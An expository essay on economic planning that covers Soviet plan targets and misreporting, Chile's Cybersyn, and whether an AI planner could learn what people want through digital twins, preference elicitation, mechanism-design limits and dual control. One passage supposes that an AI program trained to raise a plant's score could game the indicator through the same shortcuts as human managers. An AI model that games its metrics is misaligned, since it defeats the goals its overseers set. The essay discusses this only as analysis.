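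Superiors also kept changing plans that were already under way. In the ministries' archives for the Stalin years, researchers found only one annual plan labelled final, for light industry in 1939. All the others were drafts, which almost any superior could revise. In early 1933 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, rejected a plan for distributing vehicles that its own transport committee had approved, and tripled the share going to the party in Kazakhstan. The minister for the aviation industry complained in 1946 that it would be better to have one plan "than to change it twenty times".

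Intervening took a great deal of the leaders' time. According to the records Gregory and Harrison survey, the Politburo made 2,300 to 3,500 decisions a year in the 1930s, some about vegetable prices in Moscow. One meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda. Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934. He complained about the paperwork, but his subordinates had good reason to keep sending it, since he could not blame them for decisions he had made himself.

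The centre had few staff. Gregory reports in *The Dictator's Orders* that Gosplan had about 900 employees, including the statisticians, at the start of the 1930s. In a smaller planning office attached to the government, one person and a secretary handled everything to do with cars and aircraft.

### Inspectors and informers

Stalin expected people to lie about results he held them responsible for. He needed somebody to tell him the truth, so he excused Gosplan from responsibility for production, which gave it less reason to hide failures. The party's control commission and the secret police also checked on managers. This separation was sensible, but Gregory and Harrison note that most information still came from the producers, and that even the secret police could gain resources by exaggerating dangers.

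*How Much Control is Enough?* (Markevich, 2011) reports that Stalin limited the size of the control system several times and encouraged whistle-blowing as a cheaper alternative. The number of control agencies grew anyway, partly because he could not fully rely on the inspectors' loyalty. Whistle-blowers took a risk, since they often complained about an immediate superior, who could retaliate.

From June 1940 the state also treated poor discipline at work as a crime. A worker absent without permission for twenty minutes could be sentenced to up to six months of corrective labour at reduced pay, and managers who failed to report offenders could also be prosecuted. Between 1940 and June 1955 courts and tribunals passed 35.8 million sentences for crimes of all kinds, mostly workplace offences and theft of state property.

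This effort still missed most offenders. In eight ministries in 1947, almost a third of a million workers left their jobs illegally, and courts convicted fewer than 55,000. Yet workers could become criminals because their bus broke down. Officials could check whether workers were at their machines but had little idea how hard they were working, so they used attendance as another proxy for effort. Workers and managers responded by covering for each other, which took effort away from production.

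Soviet leaders also sometimes responded to failed targets by setting easier ones, and eventually they partly retreated from close surveillance. In 1931, after engineers' reports showed that the country could not make the 45 million tons of pig iron planned for 1937, Gosplan proposed a target of 25 to 30 million. The Politburo soon cut the 1932 target from 17 million tons to 9 or 10. In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, announced a reform meant to give enterprises fewer, more stable targets and reward sales instead of gross output. The reform ran into trouble, but Harrison says that under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party from 1964 to 1982, monitoring tended to become less frequent and punishments milder.

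### Managing consumption

So far this concerns how the centre dealt with producers. A planner that steers in the fuller sense would also change what people want to consume, and the evidence on that is more mixed.

Gregory and Harrison argue that Stalin wanted to maximise the economy's surplus (output minus consumption) and spend it mainly on investment. What consumers wanted mattered to him only because workers who felt underpaid worked less and might strike or rebel. The wage that gave the largest surplus was below the one workers considered fair, but not so far below that output collapsed.

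Finding that wage required a lot of information about how workers felt. Informers for the secret police reported on strikes, hostile remarks and graffiti on factory walls. The Politburo set retail prices and decided on new shops, and Stalin personally sent consumer goods to cities where productivity was falling. In 1933 and 1937 the Politburo cut investment, which Gregory and Harrison interpret partly as a concession to consumption.

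The leaders also tried to change what workers would accept. They offered the idea of building socialism as a partial substitute for pay. In the 1930s they promoted the Stakhanovite movement, which celebrated workers who broke production records and paid them steeply rising rates. Stalin seems to have abandoned it partly because it led other workers to expect higher pay. These efforts clearly count as steering. But Stalin had wanted high investment and low consumption from the start, so the steering did not result from a failed attempt to find out what people wanted.

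Later planners tried to define wants directly. Soviet institutes developed the "rational" consumption norms that Nemchinov had wanted in the objective, recommending amounts of food and clothing for each person. In the 1970s the norm for meat was roughly 80 kilograms a year, well above what people got, so it was closer to a promise than to an instruction to want less. Officials could use norms to plan without asking consumers what they wanted, but they could not make consumers adopt the norms just by writing them.

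### Chile's Cybersyn

Chile tried a very different design under its socialist president, Salvador Allende. The main history is Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, invited the British consultant Stafford Beer to help manage the growing number of nationalised firms. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisations. The system they built became known as Cybersyn.

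Engineers drew a flow chart of each plant and chose a few figures to track, such as stocks of raw materials, output and absenteeism, a rough proxy for morale. Plants were to send these figures daily by telex, a network of teleprinters, to a computer in Santiago, where software looked for statistically unusual changes. A warning went first to the plant's manager, and higher officials would hear of it only if the plant failed to solve the problem within a set time. By May 1973 the system included, at least to some extent, about 27 percent of the nationalised enterprises, and this group earned about half of the nationalised sector's revenue.

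Cybersyn's most important test came before it was finished, in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. People read the messages and gave the orders, and the statistical software played little part. The network was designed to respect the autonomy of plants, but it was also useful for central command in a crisis, and ministers chose to use it that way.

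Beer also wanted to measure how citizens felt. He proposed a meter with a dial that people could turn anywhere between unhappy and happy, for instance while watching a political broadcast. Politicians and the public would both see the combined reading. People could register a complaint without putting it into words, which is attractive if many wants are tacit. But a planner could not tell from a low reading whether people needed stoves or disliked the broadcast, and a government could raise the reading by making better broadcasts. Prototype meters were built and tried in small experiments, but the idea went no further. A military coup ended the whole project in September 1973.

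Cybersyn's daily figures were mainly meant to help a plant notice trouble and, unlike Soviet plan figures, did not determine its managers' bonuses. That should have given managers less reason to lie, but the system was too short-lived and incomplete to show whether they lied less. It also left the choice of what to produce to politicians, so it hardly tested whether a planner can learn what people want.

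### Would an AI planner do the same?

The Soviet record fits the claim that failed targets lead to monitoring and influence, but it does not show that the failures were the cause. The centre already had its own goals and a police force, and its managers had strong reasons to lie. An optimizer that relied on reports from the people it judged would share only some of these problems.

Limited attention seems the easiest to avoid. Software could read every plant's report without spending 1,700 hours in meetings. It also wouldn't reward friends unless somebody designed it to favor certain people. Gregory and Harrison describe a statistical study of requests for vehicles from a special reserve in 1932 and 1933, which found that political support helped explain who got them and economic need did not. An optimizer also wouldn't need to tolerate lies about an impossible target to save face. The terror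 was a choice by particular rulers, and planning itself doesn't require it.

The gap between indicator and goal would remain if a program set the targets. Managers whose bonuses depended on tons or roubles would still have a reason to make heavy steel or cheap grades. Replacing the managers with AI systems might not help, because a program trained to raise a plant's score could find the same shortcuts without greed or fear.

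The ratchet would also persist under any planner that uses past results to set new targets, as long as the people reporting those results expect it to do so. Programmers could in principle write software that keeps targets fixed for five years, and people might find this easier to believe than a promise from Stalin. But the planner would then be unable to use new information about capacity during that time, and whoever controlled the software could still change the targets early.

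How much people would lie depends on what they stand to gain from their reports. The planner could pay plants the same whatever they reported, but that would weaken the incentive to work. It could instead take readings from electricity meters and delivery scanners, but it would miss whatever those instruments don't record. It could also design rewards so that people do best by reporting honestly, though later theorems limit how far this can work.

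Monitoring would help any planner with bad reports, but the optimizer might not start it. An optimizer that only calculates would treat the 2,000 tons of potatoes that existed only in reports as real, and return a plan that shipped them east. Somebody would have to notice the empty shops and decide to send inspectors, as people did in the Soviet Union. People could keep doing this in an AI planner, which would make the planner as a whole more of an agent while its optimizer stayed a tool. Even then, most of the monitoring would be asking for information and checking it. The Soviet attempts to change what people wanted came from goals the leaders already had, so they are poor evidence that an AI planner would start trying to do the same.

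A less dramatic kind of influence would be harder to avoid. In 1932 the Soviet government filled 15 percent of orders for vehicles. By the end of 1934 it was filling half, and by early 1937 almost 90 percent. Production had grown, but Gregory and Harrison say that this alone cannot explain the change. Organisations had learned that each year's allocation would start from the last one, and had stopped asking for much more than they expected to get. Nobody had tried to persuade them to want fewer vehicles, and they may still have wanted at least as many as before. But an optimizer that measured demand by orders would have scored its plans as better every year.

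## How much of what people want can AI learn from records and questions?

Soviet planners judged the demand for vehicles by the orders they received, and organisations had learned to reduce their orders. A planner today could use card payments, delivery records and complaints, and it could question every household in ordinary language. So there is a strong case that a planner never has to act on the economy to learn what people want. An adequate objective doesn't require everything people know, and in the two-good economy even a large error in the weight on B could do no harm. Perhaps records can supply most of the information the objective needs, and questions can supply the rest.

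### Moving knowledge to the centre

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model part of this case mathematically in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They ask whether local managers or the chain's headquarters should own two cafés. Each party makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as getting to know the neighbourhood's tastes, and they later divide the proceeds. A manager who owns a café could earn something without headquarters, so the manager has more reason to make an effort. But headquarters can get more out of the cafés by running them together.

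Let $v$ be what a little more effort by a manager adds when that manager works with headquarters and one café. Coordinating both cafés multiplies this by $\lambda$, while a manager working alone gets only a fraction $\alpha$ of it. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. Leaving out a term that is the same either way, a manager's reward for extra effort is $\lambda v/6$ if headquarters owns the cafés, and $v/6 + \alpha v/2$ if the managers do. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

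$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. For example, if a manager alone could realise a fifth of the value, central ownership is more efficient whenever coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 percent.

Suppose that each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, and that the manager can't pass this knowledge on. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café no longer helps, because headquarters lacks the other manager's knowledge. The multiplier then drops out of the condition, and local ownership is always better. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument. If AI can turn the managers' knowledge into records, headquarters can own the records along with the cafés, and the original condition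 applies again.

AI also lets headquarters keep track of more cafés. With $N$ similar managers and the capacity to process $K$ cafés, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With 100 cafés and $\alpha = 0.2$, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can follow only 50 of them, but 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which AI turns local knowledge into records. Scanning and language models make written knowledge easier to find. Other systems learn experts' unspoken skills from records of their work, such as transcripts or eye movements. Machines also find patterns that nobody knew about, as in fraud detection. The half-empty journeys that Hayek described, or one customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, might now be visible in sales data at Walmart's head office.

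Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The samples suggest that even this system did more than read records. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. These trends fit the model, but mergers and private equity also contributed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say that past trends need not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

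Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for exceptions. People are still better than machines at working with their hands and reading faces, and machines trained on past data can fail in rare situations. Distance can also matter, since a signal to Mars and back takes at least four minutes. The law may require a human to decide, or people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of the technical exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

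All of this concerns who should control assets. The model takes the value of output as given, so nobody in it has to decide what is worth producing. Walmart also learns what to stock from customers who could shop elsewhere. Predictions work less well for highly idiosyncratic preferences, which machines "may always struggle to learn perfectly", and this is the exception that matters most for an economy's objective. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this limit only briefly, but other researchers have measured it.

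### Simulating real people

A *digital twin* is a language model that has information about a particular person and tries to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys and played games for money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent they were. A later version of the study runs the twins on Claude Opus 5.5 and withholds the answers they have to predict. On questions about matters such as politics, religion and family, it found:

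| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| A twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| A twin with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The twins with interviews and surveys beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points. Matching people's own consistency would have meant beating it by 20.2 points, so the twins got about two-thirds of the way there. This is impressive, but the twins did much worse at predicting choices about real money, such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. These results matter more to a planner, who has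 more use for predictions of how people spend scarce tokens than for predictions of their opinions.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, so the twins poorly predicted who would want something more than others. Using other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, made little difference.

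The twins did somewhat better on averages, which they missed by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues point out that this is roughly the error from asking ten people. A random sample of 1,000 people would reduce it to about 0.03, so a planner that wants an average should usually survey people. Twins would be more useful when the planner has more questions than anyone would be willing to answer.

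The gap between the studies may be partly due to how familiar the questions were. Park and colleagues used some survey answers to predict others from the same survey, while Peng and colleagues included new situations. For example, people tend to stick with whatever option is preset for them. The twins reproduced this habit strongly in a well-known experiment, whose results were probably in the language model's training data, but not in a new one. If that pattern extends to consumption, twins will be least reliable for new goods, for which a planner also has no sales records.

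The twins were also less accurate for poorer and less-educated people, and their answers favored hiring by algorithm more than people's own answers did. A planner that consulted the twins might overestimate how willing people are to let software make decisions.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tries to predict only how groups answer questions, without interviews or individual records. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. On questions held back from training, about 4.5 percent of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones. Using the national figure for every group gives 5.6 percent, so the gain is small.

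A planner deciding how many stoves to make mostly needs averages, so errors of this size might be tolerable. Deciding which household gets a stove requires information about individual people. A planner can largely avoid needing that information by letting people buy goods with tokens, but not where the plan gives goods out for free.

### Asking better questions

Business schools face this problem when they assign places on courses. The Wharton School and Columbia Business School use a system called Course Match, in which students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can adjust the value of taking any two together. In a laboratory test with 25 courses, the economists Eric Budish and Judd Kessler found that students gave values to only about half the courses and adjusted about one pair out of 300. About 16 percent would have preferred a different schedule.

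*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) adds software that models each student's preferences and has the student choose between two schedules at a time. It selects each pair based on the student's earlier answers, much as Frisch did in his interviews. In simulations calibrated to the laboratory data, ten questions raised students' average utility by 7 to 11 percent and the worst-off student's by 17 to 29 percent.

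Language models might make this even easier. In Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues' *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), each student describes their wishes once in ordinary language, such as wanting classes close together to get a day off. A language model then answers about 300 comparisons for the student. This raised the value of the student's schedule by 19.3 percent, compared with 14.2 percent when students answered 20 questions themselves. The model chose the right schedule only 72 to 75 percent of the time, but many imperfect answers together can still identify a good schedule. In a further simulation where the model was 55 percent accurate, students ended up 14 percent worse off than without its help.

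In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) did something similar for auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods. Their software reached nearly efficient results with as few as a fifth of the questions an older method needed.

These experiments used simulated people. In the course study, a computer generated the students' exact utilities and another language model turned them into a description. Every course had unlimited places, so students never competed. The results show that software can turn a good description of what someone wants into choices. It is less clear whether real students could write such a description, given how little of the original form they filled in. They would also be describing courses from an existing catalogue, which is easier than judging goods nobody has tried.

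### What purchases leave open

Purchase records don't depend on how well people can describe what they want, but the same records can fit several different objectives. Suppose a household has 60 tokens to spend on hot drinks. Coffee costs 3 tokens a packet and tea costs 2, and the household buys 30 packets of tea. If it treats the two drinks as substitutes, a packet of coffee is worth at most 1.5 packets of tea to it, but the value could be 1.4 or 0.1. If the price of coffee later falls to 2 tokens, the household will switch to coffee if the value is 1.4, but not if it is 0.1. Ten years of identical receipts won't help the planner predict whether the household will switch, but receipts from years with other prices would.

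Choices also depend on the other options available. Suppose people are choosing between a cheap heater and a quiet one. Adding a third heater that is more expensive and noisier than the quiet one can lead more of them to choose the quiet one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. A planner would then have two sets of sales figures for the same two heaters and no obvious reason to trust one over the other. Peng and colleagues' twins did not reproduce this effect or people's tendency to pick a middle option.

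A deeper problem is that people make mistakes, so what they do doesn't always match what they want. Somebody who pays for a gym and never goes may want to exercise but lack willpower, or may just like being a member. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and an account of how well the person pursues it. The same actions could come from someone who pursues a goal perfectly or from someone who wants exactly the opposite and fails at every step. More records of the same behaviour would fit both explanations equally well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible ones.

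In practice, a planner can learn a lot about what people want by assuming that they usually buy food because they want to eat it. Problems arise when two reasonable assumptions lead to plans that differ by more than the margin. If smokers buy cigarettes but say they wish they didn't, somebody has to decide whether to count the purchases or the regrets. A language model could guess what most people would say about this, but the planner would then rely on an assumption about human nature that its purchase records can't test.

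### When answers decide who gets what

The elicitation experiments also assumed that people answer honestly. This becomes doubtful once the answers affect what they receive. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing among four courses with one place each, which they value as follows:

| | Pottery | Law | History | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Ana and Ben submit rankings, and a computer uses them to pick one course for Ana, then two for Ben, then one more for Ana. If both are honest, Ana gets pottery and music, worth 11 to her, and Ben gets law and history, worth 15 to him. But Ana knows that Ben doesn't want pottery. If she ranks law first, she gets law and then pottery, worth 16. Ben is left with history and music, worth 6, so the total falls from 26 to 22. Harvard Business School used a draft of this general kind, and Soumalias and Zamanlooy's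 paper cites evidence that students had strong incentives to misreport and that the welfare losses were large.

Several theorems show that better rules can't remove this problem entirely. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz showed that when a limited number of people trade goods they already own, no rule can always produce an efficient result, leave nobody worse off and make honesty everyone's best policy. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a similar result for collective decisions. They considered rules that don't use chance, where at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order. Among these rules, only a dictatorship ensures that nobody can gain by lying.

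Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about one buyer and one seller also shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best rules that are voluntary and need no subsidy, the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. They miss the worthwhile trades with smaller gains but capture about 84 percent of the possible gains overall.

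Whether that is good enough depends on the margin. A planner can also give up one of the conditions, for example by subsidising trades or making participation compulsory. It could also charge people for what they claim. If a single generator goes to the village that reports the highest value, and that village pays the amount of the second-highest report, no village acting alone gains by lying. But the villages then have to spend something they would rather keep, which brings back the binding budgets that Ova says a planner cannot do without.

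Having many participants also encourages honest reporting. Course Match gives students roughly equal budgets of artificial money and computes prices for the courses. Among thousands of students, one person's report hardly affects the prices, so reporting honestly is close to the best strategy. Households in a national plan would be in a similar position. There is less protection against misreporting by factories, regions or professional associations, which may be large enough for their reports to change the plan.

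### Checking the answers

These theorems assume that people have private information that nobody else can check, but AI could check some of it by comparing a factory's stated capacity with its electricity use, or a town's request for stoves with the number of homes that already have one. Suppose a town gains $g$ points by lying, but if the planner catches the lie, which happens with probability $p$, the town loses that gain and a further $F$ points as a penalty. The town benefits from lying, on average, only if $(1-p)g > pF$. If the gain is 5 points and the planner catches one lie in five, the penalty has to be at least 20 points to deter lying. If the planner catches half of all lies, a 5-point penalty is enough.

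This works best for facts. A planner can't directly measure how much Ana likes law, and her digital twin would be a poor substitute for a measurement. In Park and colleagues' study, twins prompted with interviews and surveys failed to match about 27 percent of people's answers, although nobody had an obvious reason to lie. When people were asked again, their own answers changed about 20 percent of the time. A planner that punished every mismatch would therefore punish many honest people.

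Purchases with tokens are harder to fake, but if households learn that buying more heating oil this year will bring them a larger ration next year, some will buy oil they don't need. To keep people from gaining by distorting the records, the planner might have to ignore some of its most informative data.

### What the sceptics reply

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu calls AI planning an interesting thought experiment that offers only a superficial answer to Hayek. He argues that Hayek cared as much about how an economy creates information while adapting to change as about how it uses existing information. He also quotes Hayek that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and takes this to mean that even a very powerful language model could not deal with it.

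That inference seems too quick, since Hayek objected to statistical totals, whereas a language model can read one student's explanation of why two courses belong together. Acemoglu's point about creating information is harder to answer, because a planner can't learn a preference by reading if it hasn't formed yet. He also warns about power, arguing that during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Better knowledge of what people want doesn't protect them if the planner's objective gives their wants no weight.

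In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines argued more broadly in its mission statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". Cafe Hayek quotes this claim from a Wall Street Journal report of 16 July. The company thinks a centralized AI would face the same difficulty. Its example is a shopkeeper who rearranges goods and prices, and keeps revising both aims and methods in response to what happens. It contrasts this with chess and mathematics, where AI can advance quickly on its own because the goal is fixed and easy to express, and all the relevant information is available.

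The contrast is useful, since an economy's objective is neither fixed nor easy to express. But the statement offers little evidence that AI can't learn a large part of what the shopkeeper knows, and Thinking Machines has an interest in the conclusion. The company provides a platform for customising AI models, and its *Inkling* (2026) introduces a model for people to adapt to their own needs. "Fleeting" is probably the strongest of the statement's four adjectives, because a planner could update its records every minute and still be late if the shopkeeper's aims change while serving a customer.

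Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes the stronger claim that tacit knowledge comes from experience of a particular context, and that no regression analysis can replace that experience. This seems right about many skills, but a planner can order a product without knowing how to make it, as with the light bulbs.

### How far records and questions go

A passive planner could probably do well with goods that people already buy regularly. If households spend tokens, sales show roughly what they want at current prices, and their responses to past price changes show something about how they would respond to new prices. It would still misjudge individual households, but they could correct many of these mistakes themselves by buying something else.

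An AI would have to ask people about ends that nobody buys individually, and asking has become much cheaper. Park and colleagues paid each participant 60 dollars for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, or about 63,000 dollars in total. Removing 80 percent of each interview lowered the accuracy of the interview-based twins only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so shorter interviews might do nearly as well. At that price, a government could ask a large sample of citizens every year how they would trade parks against clinics. People would have some reason to exaggerate, but each answer would have little effect on the result. Somebody would still have to choose how much weight each person gets in Harsanyi's sum.

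A planner that asks people what they want could therefore plausibly have an adequate objective for next year's food, heating and clothing, and perhaps for many public services. It would do worse on goods that people know only from a description, because they may answer truthfully and still guess wrong about how much they would want them. If it supplied nothing until people could say reliably how much they wanted it, it would tend to keep producing what they already knew. This might do very little harm over one year, but over twenty it could mean missing goods as important as television was in Lange's day.

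## When must a planner experiment on the economy to learn?

Suppose a planner can supply one of two goods in each of ten periods. Good X is worth 6 points a period. Good Y is new and is equally likely to be worth 10 points a period or 0. The planner can find out which only by supplying Y, because people who have never tried it can only guess if asked.

| Planner | Total if Y is worth 10 | Total if Y is worth 0 | Average |
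|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on averages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tries Y first | 100 | 54 | 77 |
| Knows the answer beforehand | 100 | 60 | 80 |

Y is worth 5 on average, so a planner that acts on averages supplies X. It learns nothing about Y, so it makes the same choice every period. A planner that tries Y first either keeps supplying it or switches to X for the other nine periods. Trying Y first gains 17 points on average. The remaining 3 points are the expected loss to the people the experiment is run on, who have an even chance of losing 6 points' worth of X in the first period and getting nothing in return.

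If there are $N$ periods and Y is good with probability $p$, trying it first beats supplying only X when

$$p > \frac{6}{4N+6}.$$

A 14 percent chance that Y is good is enough to justify a trial if the planner has ten periods. With only one period, the chance has to exceed 60 percent, because the planner has no later period in which to use what the trial reveals.

### An action can do two jobs

Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed a general theory of such problems, known as *dual control*. If a controller doesn't fully know the system it regulates, its actions can both move the system toward a goal and show how the system works. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) points out that the same problem is called the exploration-exploitation trade-off in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

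*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) analyses a very simple model. A controller chooses an input $u$ and observes $y = \theta u + e$, where $\theta$ is unknown and $e$ is random noise with a variance of 1. In an economy, $u$ could be the amount of a good supplied, $\theta$ what a unit is worth, and $y$ a rough measure of the benefit. If the controller's uncertainty about $\theta$ has variance $P$ before the observation, it has variance $P/(1+Pu^2)$ afterwards, so a larger input teaches it more. If $P$ is 1, supplying nothing leaves the variance at 1, supplying one unit cuts it to 0.5, and supplying three units cuts it to 0.1.

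### When estimating first is enough

Some planners lose nothing by ignoring all this. Suppose a planner wants 100 tonnes of grain in a warehouse and ships $u$ tonnes there. Its estimate of the present stock is $m$, with variance $V$, and the cost of missing the target is the square of the miss. The expected cost is then

$$(m + u - 100)^2 + V.$$

The shipment doesn't affect $V$, so the planner should ship $100 - m$ tonnes, as if its estimate were correct. An experiment would also have no value if next month's count will be equally accurate whatever the planner ships. Control theorists call this property *certainty equivalence*. It holds when the system is linear, costs are quadratic, the noise follows a bell curve and the planner's actions don't affect how uncertain it will be later.

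In the 1970s Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the last condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof that it is necessary, and a counterexample, according to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026). Wang and colleagues show that acting on the current estimate can be the best choice at a given step even if the action changes what the controller learns, provided this doesn't change its expected future costs. For example, if Y could only be worth 4 or 0, a trial would show which, but the planner would supply X either way.

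### Which conditions does an economy break?

An economy breaks all of the main conditions to some extent. Falling short of heating fuel by some amount in January does far more harm than having the same amount left over, so losses are not quadratic. Sales records exist only for goods that somebody supplied, so what a planner learns depends on what it does. The planner also doesn't know exactly how strongly people and factories will respond to its decisions. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) pointed out in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* that this uncertainty makes the control problem nonlinear even if every equation in the economic model is linear.

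Suppose some of the grain spoils on the way, and the share that arrives has mean $\hat b$ and variance $V_b$. The expected cost becomes

$$(m + \hat b u - 100)^2 + V + V_b u^2.$$

The last term grows with the shipment, which is a reason to ship less. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this effect caution. They call the opposing effect probing: the planner has a reason to ship more because a larger shipment shows more clearly how much grain arrives.

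They simulated seven versions of a two-period problem with a policy lever of unknown strength. In one version, the lever was equally likely to push in either direction, so its average effect was zero. A controller that acted on this average left the lever alone, learned nothing about it, and had a loss of 24.1. The best policy used the lever in the first period just to see which way it pushed, and reduced the loss to 17.6. But in five of the other versions, the best first move was smaller than the one based on averages, so caution mattered more than probing. Even controllers not designed to learn gained information about the lever whenever they used it, which Bar-Shalom and Tse call "accidental learning".

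Too much caution can stop learning entirely. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a controller that acts less when it is more uncertain, so it may never act and thus stay uncertain. How much this matters depends on how much the controller knows at the start. In *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, Umenberger and Schön (2019) cite a proof that acting on estimates is nearly optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs, but warn that doing so can fail to keep a system stable when the uncertainty is large. A planner with years of records on bread and heating probably needs few deliberate experiments with them. The case for experimenting is much stronger for goods like Y, which the plan would otherwise never include.

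Similarly, Svensson and Williams (2007) find in *Bayesian and Adaptive Optimal Policy under Model Uncertainty* that the best government policy typically includes some experimentation when nobody can observe the economy's structure.

### Lange's prices as experiments

Lange's planning board would have learned by setting prices and watching for shortages. Suppose plants order $160 - 4p$ tonnes of steel at a price of $p$, and 100 tonnes are available. The right price is 15, but the board doesn't know the formula. It starts at 10, and plants order 120 tonnes. If it raises the price by half a point for each tonne of shortage, the price goes to 20, plants order 80 tonnes, and 20 tonnes pile up. The same rule then lowers the price to 10, and it keeps alternating between 10 and 20.

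Raising the price by a quarter of a point per tonne would have reached 15 in one step, but nobody could know that without first knowing how strongly plants respond. A board that remembered both results could work it out, since two points determine a straight line. It would learn from both wrong prices, but each would be an experiment on the public. At a price of 10, some plants go without steel and their workers stand idle, while at 20, plants that could have used the steel can't afford it.

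Lange acknowledged that every price change brings gains and losses to different groups, who may resist further changes, and that price adjustment can swing back and forth or never settle. Partly for this reason, he preferred a computer, which, once it has the equations, can test wrong prices without imposing them on anyone.

The board learns mostly by accident, so it isn't quite a probing planner, which acts in order to learn. In a shortage, it would raise the price even if doing so taught it nothing, because a higher price reduces the shortage. The public still bears the cost of these price changes, whether or not the board makes them in order to learn.

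Hayek (1940), in *Socialist Calculation III*, granted that trial and error could work if conditions stayed roughly constant. But conditions change every day, so the outcome depends on how quickly prices adjust. He complained that neither Lange nor H. D. Dickinson, who had proposed a similar scheme, stated how long each price would stay in force. If prices are fixed for a year, a mistake does damage all year, but if they are reset every week, the board may react to chance fluctuations.

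Hayek also noted that ships, buildings and much machinery are made to order, and that producers rarely make the same product twice within a short time. This seriously limits learning by experiment, because the result of one trial may not apply to any later case. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Society*, Hoff (1949) thought planners would have to test each capital good in every conceivable combination, and run all the tests at once so that conditions stayed the same. With only 20 kinds of machine, each either used or left out, they would need over a million tests. Planners looking for a good enough plan could run far fewer.

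### Machines that are unsure what people want

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have built this kind of learning into the objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced what are now called *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the machine a reason to learn about the reward and the person a reason to teach it.

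In one of their examples, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ points and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52, someone who ignored the machine would make two paperclips, because they are worth slightly more. If the machine started out treating every value of $\theta$ as equally likely, it would then estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 points. If the person instead makes one of each, and the machine takes this to mean that the two are worth about the same, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. Making one of each loses 0.04 points on the person's own items and gains 3.2 on the machine's.

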